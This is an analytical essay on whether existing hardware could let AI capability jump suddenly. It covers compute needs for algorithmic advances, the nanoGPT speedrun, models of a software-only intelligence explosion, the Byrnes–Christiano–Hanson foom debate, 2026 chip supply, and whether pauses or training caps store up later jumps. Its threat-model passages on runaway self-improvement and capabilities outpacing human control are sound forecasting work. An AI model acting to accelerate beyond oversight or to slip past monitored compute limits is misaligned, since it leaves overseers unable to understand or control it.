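An advance that helps only at scale may still take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogs 36 advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, and about half with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. All the experiments in the transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than twice what it took to train the paper's larger translation model.

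These estimates are low because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at scale. The computation per advance also grew about 2.5 times a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew 1.3 times. If the trend continues, the typical advance of 2028 will need about a thousand H100s.

Small experiments can also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea might lower performance in a small test and still be the better choice at scale. Sparse attention came close to being such a case for Sanderson's group. A laboratory with only small machines could find such an idea and discard it.

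### A race on fixed hardware

The nanoGPT speedrun keeps the hardware fixed while ideas improve. Contestants race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set prediction error on eight H100s. The starting time in early 2024 was 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record was 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. Wang (2026) reported in June that Recursive, a company that uses AI to do AI research, had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

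That is a 35-fold gain in a little over two years on the same chips, so the first contestants were using their H100s very inefficiently. The gain came from dozens of changes, including rotary embeddings, a new way of adjusting the weights, and less precise arithmetic. The first 15-fold gain came within a year and the next 2.3-fold gain took seventeen months, which suggests that the easy improvements came first. Some of the early gain came from updating a 2019 recipe with ideas that others had already published.

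Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that a slightly better model now costs about $73, a 600-fold drop. Many of the savings came from the speedrun. If chip performance per dollar improved 1.37-fold each year, chips account for a factor of about nine, leaving a factor of about 65 for better methods and data.

The speedrun fixes the hardware for the winning run but not for the search that leads to it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents, Codex and Claude Code, working for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer Nvidia chip, and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Finding this 2 per cent improvement took thousands of times as much computing as one winning run. Owners of old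 machines can use the finished recipe but might never have been able to find it themselves.

The small fixed target also favors ideas that help small models, because contestants gain nothing from a change that helps only at a much larger scale. The contest therefore can't show whether larger machines have more or less unused capacity than small ones.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

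The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 10 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use about 20 per cent more computing per researcher. A company with an elasticity of zero will keep the ratio the same whatever the prices, like a taxi firm that needs one driver per car.

The elasticity matters because AI may soon supply enormous amounts of research labor. If it is above 1, more labor can keep making up for a fixed stock of chips, but if it is below 1, progress reaches a limit however many researchers there are.

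Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labor from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so the cost of an experiment close to their size rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

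The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts, and neither is strong. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report of how OpenAI divided its spending between research and training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is a serious problem because the estimate is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number.

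### Software-only acceleration

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI progress could speed up even with no new chips. Once AI systems can do the research, a better algorithm lets the same chips run more of them, and they find the next algorithm sooner. But ideas also get harder to find, so the outcome depends on how many times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If it doubles more than once, the number of AI systems doing research grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If it doubles less than once, progress slows.

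Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects estimates of this number, including 0.83 for chess programs, 1.2 for computer vision, 1.89 for language models, and Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60 per cent chance that such a feedback loop would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

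The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the objection in numbers before answering it. If computing and labor count equally, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, unlimited research labor on fixed chips can multiply the pace of progress by at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)):

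| Elasticity σ | Highest possible speed, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in American manufacturing, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.7. If AI research worked the same way, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed it up only fivefold without more computing power, and the pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find.

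Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide. Factory studies cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, while AI could increase research labor by many orders of magnitude. Researchers can also redesign experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop bad ones early. And with a more efficient training method, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them.

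A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better methods don't make more of them possible. Forethought responds that the world's computing power has grown more slowly than the largest training runs for ten years. Fewer such experiments have therefore been possible, it argues, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed.

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues weaken that response. If much of the measured progress came from running a few compute-dependent ideas on ever larger budgets, it would have looked steady even if new ideas had become rarer, and it would slow once the budgets stopped growing. Epoch AI makes this connection but doesn't consider it decisive. The dependence on scale makes acceleration less likely, but Epoch AI also guesses that software improves about tenfold a year, faster than most analyses of the feedback loop assume,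 which makes acceleration more likely.

Forethought estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers another possible limit, the need for millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that this would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

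Tadepalli's model adds a second condition. AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it can do, and also take over the remaining tasks quickly enough that people don't slow the whole process. The efficiency condition is the closer of the two to its threshold. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which puts the returns at 1.07, just above the threshold. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability.

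The model probably overstates what researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips, because it leaves out the compute used for experiments. Laboratories had far more computing power each year as well as more staff, but the model attributes all the gains in efficiency to the staff.

### Which account fits the past cases

| Method | What it took to find | Does the gain grow with scale? | Did machines wait for it? |
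|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | Pencil and paper | Yes, from about 6-fold at 32 points to 100-fold at 1,024 | About 12 years |
| RSA | Pencil and paper | Not applicable, since it did something new | No, it waited for machines |
| LDPC codes | Pencil and paper | Yes, with longer blocks | Only from the late 1980s |
| Stockfish 8 | Huge numbers of test games | Yes, its lead was smaller on the slowest machines | About 10 years |
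| Deep learning | Small computers, then GPUs | Yes | 2–3 years |
| Transformers | Eight GPUs | Yes | Up to 6 years, though key parts dated from 2014–2016 |
| Reasoning models | A model as strong as GPT-4 | Yes, with a better starting model | About 18 months |

The methods that needed no machines are the ones a mathematician could check on paper. Nobody has to run the FFT to know that it gives the right answer in fewer steps. But no one can yet prove that a network design will learn well, so machine learning researchers have to train it and see. (Their experiments also favor whatever suits the chips they own, as in the hardware lottery.)

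An idea that can be worked out on paper won't necessarily come late, though. Gallager and the inventors of RSA were years ahead of the machines they needed. Ideas that don't depend on scale can arrive early or late, and only the FFT clearly came into wide use long after suitable machines existed.

Chess doesn't fit either account neatly, since old desktops could have run Stockfish 8 but not the huge number of test games used to develop it. Magic's cheap 2026 training run is similar. Its method might have mostly worked on 2020 hardware, but researchers spent six more years and much larger budgets finding it.

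## From past cases to a jump in AI capability, premise by premise

The case for a sudden jump in AI capability rests on four premises. Enough hardware to run far more capable AI already exists, or soon will. Nobody has yet found the method that would make use of it, and that method may come as one insight instead of many small ones. Once somebody finds it, the owners of existing machines can switch to it immediately. Rivals, governments and the public then can't adjust in time.

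If the premises were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 per cent. But they aren't independent. If the method needed very little computing power, enough hardware would almost certainly exist for it, and its discoverer could probably use it before anyone else noticed. People who expect a jump usually have a method like that in mind, while people who doubt one usually picture a method that needs a lot of hardware.

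### A simple method on modest hardware

Yudkowsky long expected a small group, not a large industry, to build the first AI as capable as a person. On this view, human brains and institutions are very inefficient at research, so an AI able to do AI research would soon be much better at it than people, and would use each improvement to find the next. Supporters and critics call the result "foom". *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critic's essay, describes it as an AI going from one person's ability to a whole civilization's within days or hours.

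A newer version of the argument doesn't depend on self-improvement. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argued that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that somebody could discover and program. He thinks the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated in about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that one design invented farming, computers and rockets.

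Byrnes thinks language models lack this core. They get most of their ability from imitating human text, and companies make up for what is missing with more computing power and engineering. Byrnes guesses that, with the right algorithm, a single gaming graphics card could train and run an AI that works as well and as fast as a person. Training it would take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022.

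Byrnes expects the change to be very quick. Once the new approach did something clearly impressive, it might need between zero and 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. That might take two years, or no time at all if the training run that produced the first impressive results also reached superintelligence. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to do it.

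These numbers depend on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, which many people dispute. For example, the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each connection equals one weight and takes up one byte, the weights alone would fill more than 3,000 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. A connection may well be equivalent to much less than one weight, but nobody understands the cortex well enough to say.

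The claim that enough hardware exists would hold even if the brain's computation were much greater than estimated. A common but very uncertain guess is that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, about the speed of one H100. By age twenty, it would have done about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Eighty H100s at full speed could do that in about three months, for around $350,000 at $2 an hour per GPU. If some algorithm learns as efficiently as a person does, many companies and universities could already pay to run it.

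### Why others expect weaker versions first

Christiano, who proposed the two-way test for chess programs, has argued for years that AI progress will be fairly continuous. He reasons that someone will have an incomplete but useful version of a powerful method before anyone has a complete one, and that its users will improve it. He expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it ever doubles within one year. An AI's advantages over people, such as speed and easy copying, should also show up early, when they can make up for its doing the work less well.

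Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that lets a method do impressive things but stops it from going much further, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and can't see what that bottleneck would be for a brain-like algorithm. Byrnes compares such an algorithm to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled person took most of the work, and going far past it took little more. Language models get human-level answers almost automatically from human text, so an early brain-like program would look useless beside them and attract little money or attention.

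The economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea that one team could get far ahead. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky and colleagues, later collected as a book, he began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose founders tell investors that their tools improve one another so quickly that the company will secretly outgrow most of the world economy. Hanson argued that investors should be very skeptical, because most companies already use tools to make better tools, and improvements come from all over the economy. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse and tried to use its own inventions to invent faster. The work was brilliant, but Engelbart never got far ahead of everyone else.

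Yudkowsky answered that such a takeover has happened before, when human brains appeared among animals. He and Hanson were partly arguing about which past cases are relevant to AI. If AI resembles a new industrial tool, there are hundreds of precedents and few sudden jumps, but if it resembles the first human mind, there is only one precedent, which doesn't help much with timing.

Grace's work on past trends supports the first comparison. It found that jumps worth more than a century of progress are rare, and that algorithms in six fields improved mostly by small steps. Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential seldom have breakthroughs that somebody could have made many years earlier. The disagreement is about whether the undiscovered algorithm in the cortex makes AI an exception.

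### The supply of AI hardware in late 2026

Second Thoughts compares the start of the AI boom to the arrival of the World Wide Web. The web spread quickly because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the world already had a huge chip industry, vast amounts of digital text, and office work that people did on computers. By 2026 AI companies had used up much of that unused capacity.

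Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and Epoch AI's *AI chip production* give these growth rates:

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3-fold | since 2022 |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 2.6-fold | most recent year |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | most recent year |
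| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | recent trend |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | recent trend |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate about ninety times the $433 million it spent in 2023. Its spending has grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, and each dollar buys more computing power than it used to, so Anthropic must be getting a growing share of the stock.

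Demand for computing power has grown faster than supply. An AI agent can work for minutes or hours on one request, and a software engineer running several agents can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. AI providers have responded by tightening usage limits and charging by the amount used. Most people in the industry had expected GPUs to be worth replacing after three to five years. Rents for H100s had been falling as the chips aged, but then rose sharply because customers would take any chip they could get.

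The AI overhang that Jones described in 2020 was largely money that companies had yet to spend on chips, and money is no longer so plentiful relative to chips. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will take most of the world's output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027. If the forecast is right, giving AI all the remaining DRAM in 2027 would increase its supply by only 45 per cent.

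Some machines still sit idle for a while. xAI couldn't make full use of its Colossus 1 data center, so it handed the site over to Anthropic. In a shortage, other companies quickly take over such machines, which leaves few idle when a new method appears.

### Busy machines can still be wasteful

A shortage of chips is weak evidence about whether capacity is being wasted, because chips can be fully busy running inefficient algorithms. Computers were also in short supply in 1965, when they were still computing Fourier transforms with slow algorithms.

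The best evidence of waste today is how quickly the cost of a given result falls. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Second Thoughts uses tenfold. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.37-fold a year, the remaining sevenfold drop comes mostly from better methods and smaller models that do the same work, though lower profit margins may account for part of it. In hindsight, a company serving customers a year ago used perhaps seven times as much chip time as it needed. Magic's training run, which matched a strong open model with a fiftieth of its training computation, suggests even more waste in training.

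If companies had spare chips, a method that halves the computation per answer would cut their costs. In the 2026 shortage, it lets a company serve twice as many customers the same day, without approving a purchase or waiting for a factory. A shortage therefore makes wasted capacity more valuable and quicker to use.

But a shortage also gives people a strong reason to look for savings, so they soon find the obvious ones. In 1965, by contrast, few people were looking for a faster Fourier transform. The remaining savings can be hard to get. According to Second Thoughts, Anthropic's attempts to free up computing capacity made its coding agent worse at least three times, and the company took more than a month to fix one of these problems.

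### How many copies a training cluster could run

The copies sense of "overhang" concerns how many copies of a finished model the machines that trained it can run. A rough answer needs surprisingly little information. Training takes about six FLOPs per weight for each token of text, and running the model takes about two. Let P be the number of weights, N the number of tokens in the training text, t the training time in seconds, and v the number of tokens a second that each copy writes. Then

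cluster speed = 6PN / t

computation per copy per second = 2Pv

number of copies = 3N / (t · v)

The number of weights cancels out, because a bigger model needs a bigger cluster to train in the same time, and that cluster can run as many copies of the bigger model as the smaller cluster could of the smaller one.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and each copy writes ten tokens a second, nearly twice as fast as most people read. The training cluster could run about 580,000 copies. If the model has a trillion weights and uses all of them for every token, training would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is within the range of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

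The real number would be smaller. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. If they do a fifth as much useful arithmetic when running the model as when training it, the cluster could run about 116,000 copies. The guess that GPT-4 trained on 10,000 GPUs and ran on sets of eight gives only 1,250 sets, but each set can answer many users at once.

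Better training methods raise the number of copies a cluster can run. If a new method trained an equally good model with a fiftieth of the computation, and the saving came equally from fewer weights and less text, the model would have about a seventh as many weights. The old cluster could then run about 820,000 copies instead of 116,000.

The formula leaves out RL, which can take as much computation as pre-training. It also counts only the training cluster. Epoch AI lists an Anthropic and Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At a twentieth of its peak speed, the data center could run 1.75 million copies of the trillion-weight model.

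In late 2026 most of these chips are busy running other copies. That would be a serious obstacle if a better model needed idle chips, but a company can replace an old model with a new one of the same size by loading different weights. A company already running a million copies for its customers could have a million copies of the better model within days. Its customers would get better answers, and nobody would have to give up any chips.

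What the copies can accomplish depends on how good each one is. No model in Epoch AI's test of office work met its standard for an employee, and running a million copies of a model that can't finish a job won't get the job done. But the first model to meet the standard could fill a very large number of positions at once. This is the strongest part of the argument for a jump, because it requires only a threshold and a large installed base, without a new method or spare machines.

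### One insight or many

The history of algorithms in general gives some support to the idea that a single insight could bring a large improvement. Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, rare steps, and the ideas behind the FFT and RL for reasoning models are simple to state.

Machine learning has mostly advanced through many improvements together. AlexNet and the transformer each combined several earlier advances, and the nanoGPT record fell through dozens of changes. Two compute-dependent advances have contributed a lot to progress since 2012, but they helped gradually as budgets grew, so they are weak evidence that progress depends on rare insights.

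Researchers have also built several rivals to the transformer, such as Mamba and xLSTM, which roughly match it without clearly beating it. One reading, which counts against Byrnes, is that the design matters less than people think and most progress comes from scale. Another, which fits his view, is that all these designs share a limit because they learn in the same way, from the same text. The results so far don't show which reading is right.

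Recent insights have mostly sped up AI progress rather than caused sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, with the change coming at about the time reasoning models appeared. If one simple idea, given large budgets, nearly doubled the pace, a better idea could increase it further. But Byrnes's argument requires a far bigger change, from a program that seems irrelevant to one that surpasses people.

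Byrnes gave the Riemann hypothesis as a reason not to assume that somebody would already have found such an idea. A proof would have earned $1 million and lasting fame, yet nobody had found one. Many brilliant people wanted a proof, but it came only in November 2026, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, and it relied on AI.

The way it was found fits Byrnes's picture less well. Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools like search engines and programming software. By August 2026, according to Epoch AI, 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April, and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. If AI is now this useful for finding ideas, the companies that run the most of it have a better chance of finding the next method than a small group does. The company that found it would already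 own many chips, and other companies would be looking for the same method.

### Switching machines to a new method

A new method can use existing machines immediately only if it suits them. The AI chips of 2026 are very good at multiplying matrices, so a transformer with better training would run on them right away. Programmers also already have the software to write it, whereas researchers in 2005 had to write neural networks as graphics operations. An algorithm copied from the cortex might suit AI chips badly, as capsule networks did.

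How well chips fit the work matters even for one kind of model. According to Epoch AI's figures, the total computing power of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in one year, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of computing power therefore rose nearly 1.8-fold. This gap arose between successive generations of chips built for similar work, and a method that works on a different principle could face a much larger one.

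A large gain could make up for a poor fit between a method and the chips. If a method needs a thousandth of the arithmetic but uses the chips at a tenth of their usual efficiency, it still runs a hundred times faster. Byrnes's scenario therefore allows for a good deal of mismatch, whereas the same tenfold loss of efficiency would cancel an ordinary tenfold improvement.

Ownership matters too, because a leading AI company can move its own chips between models whenever it likes, while a small group would have to rent chips and, in 2026, bid against everyone else for them. The group could still rent eighty H100s for three months, so the shortage wouldn't stop it from training its first model cheaply. But the shortage would make it much harder to run a million copies of that model, unless each copy could run on something like a gaming card. In that case convertible capacity would be enormous,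 because gamers own so many graphics cards.

The past cases support only a weaker claim, that switching is fast when the machines are general enough, the software exists and the owners have a reason to switch. The FFT met all three conditions once programs were available, but graphics cards lacked suitable software until CUDA, and most website owners long saw no need for elliptic curves.

### Whether anyone could adjust in time

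Rivals replicated the advance within two years in most of the earlier cases. Second Thoughts estimates the real lag of Chinese models at about eight months, compared with the usual estimate of three to six, because these models do better on benchmarks than in real use. No leader in these cases got far enough ahead to escape competition.

However, a lag of a few months is short only at the present pace of research. If AI did research ten times as fast, a rival six months behind would lack progress that now takes five years. The rival would also still be slow, because it wouldn't yet have the system that sped up the leader. Past replication lags would then be a poor guide, since they were all measured when a head start didn't multiply the leader's speed. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, which is one early sign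 of such an effect.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns of a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It adds that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole industry. The signatories have seen models that the public hasn't, but the statement presents no measurements, so it is better evidence of what insiders fear than of how likely a jump is.

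The public has had mixed success at adjusting to what AI can already do. Epoch AI found that American adults correctly identified images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator, about 71 per cent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. The evidence on cyberattacks is more reassuring so far. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5, and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. However, the survey covered only three months and could easily have missed a rise in attacks on companies.

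Slow adoption gives society time to prepare only for effects that need many users, so the premise that nobody can adjust in time is much weaker for jobs and economic output than for hacking or AI research.

### The dramatic cases are the ones people remember

One objection to predicting a jump in AI from the FFT and AlexNet is that people chose these cases for their spectacular results. Algorithms that bring small speedups are rarely written about, so a list of famous cases exaggerates how often a new method greatly increases what existing hardware can do.

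The selection bias makes the disappointing results on this list more informative. RSA had to wait for faster machines, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its trend. Disappointing results are also common in Sherry and Thompson's less selective sample, where about half of the algorithm families had barely improved.

A second bias works in the opposite direction, because a history can include only the overhangs people have already discovered. If an undiscovered brain-like algorithm could run on today's graphics cards, no list would include it. This is a reason not to treat past cases as an upper limit, but it doesn't suggest that any particular undiscovered method exists.

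Byrnes lists ideas that came years later than they could have, including wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose thickest part sits where the hitter most often meets the ball. Few people were working hard on luggage or the shape of bats, which fits Grace's finding that jumps are most common in features that aren't a product's main point. Byrnes's other examples, Bitcoin and nuclear chain reactions, are closer to the kind of case the argument requires, though building nuclear bombs still took a huge budget after physicists had the idea.

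The base rate also depends on the period, because the argument about AI needs a jump around the time AI matches people, not just at some point in the technology's history. An average trend in AI Impacts' collection had a 0.1 per cent chance of a large jump each year, or 1 per cent over a decade. Sempere's yearly rate gives about 10 per cent over a decade. Far more people work on AI than on the average technology, which should leave fewer easy discoveries, but AI can also speed up its own development, which could make a jump larger. An estimate somewhat above or below the 1 to 10 per cent range could be reasonable, but one far outside it needs a specific reason.

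### Whether a pause stores up a jump

The scale-up sense of "overhang" comes up when someone proposes slowing AI down. Critics of such proposals say that chips will pile up during a pause, so progress afterwards will be sudden. In late 2026, they had a small real example to argue about.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but said the industry needed to slow down. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend), according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). ABC News reported the delay the same day in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety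 concerns* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland disagrees about the size of the effect. The AI Futures Project's model estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and didn't stop its research. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether Anthropic would use the chips for later stages of training, in which case it might have done much the same without an announcement.

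The group expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Applied to every new model from January 2027, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the best older model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

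The jump in capability that could follow a six-week delay is also small. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the world's AI computing power grows by about 12 per cent in six weeks. Anthropic's own computing power might grow by 17 per cent if it rises in line with the company's spending. If Anthropic had stopped all research during the delay, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, the company would then work about 8 per cent faster at each level of capability than it would have without the pause. It would need well over a year to make up the six weeks.

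A longer limit on training computation could become less protective every year, because it would hold back the scale of training but not the methods. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a government capped training runs at their current size for three years while companies kept buying chips, the largest permitted run would be 1/125 the size it would have been on that trend. If training methods improved threefold a year over the same period, a run at the cap would do what took 27 times as much computation when the cap began.

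Companies would probably keep buying chips under a cap, because there is now large demand for chips to run agents. Skeptics of the overhang argument say a cap would cut demand for chips, so fewer would pile up, which was a strong point when companies bought chips largely to train models. The chips used for agents would be busy when the cap ended, so a laboratory that wanted to use them for a huge training run would have to take them away from paying customers.

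AI Impacts points out that a cap leads to rapid progress later only if companies can catch up after the government suddenly lifts it or they evade it. A law could expire on a fixed date, a court could strike it down, or a foreign rival's success could frighten a government into repealing it. AI Impacts therefore advises anyone designing a cap to plan how it will end, and suggests raising the limit gradually. It also notes that runs above 10²⁶ FLOPs would be much easier for inspectors to monitor than runs above 10²⁰. If Byrnes is right about the missing algorithm, the dangerous run would be one of the small ones, which are harder to monitor.
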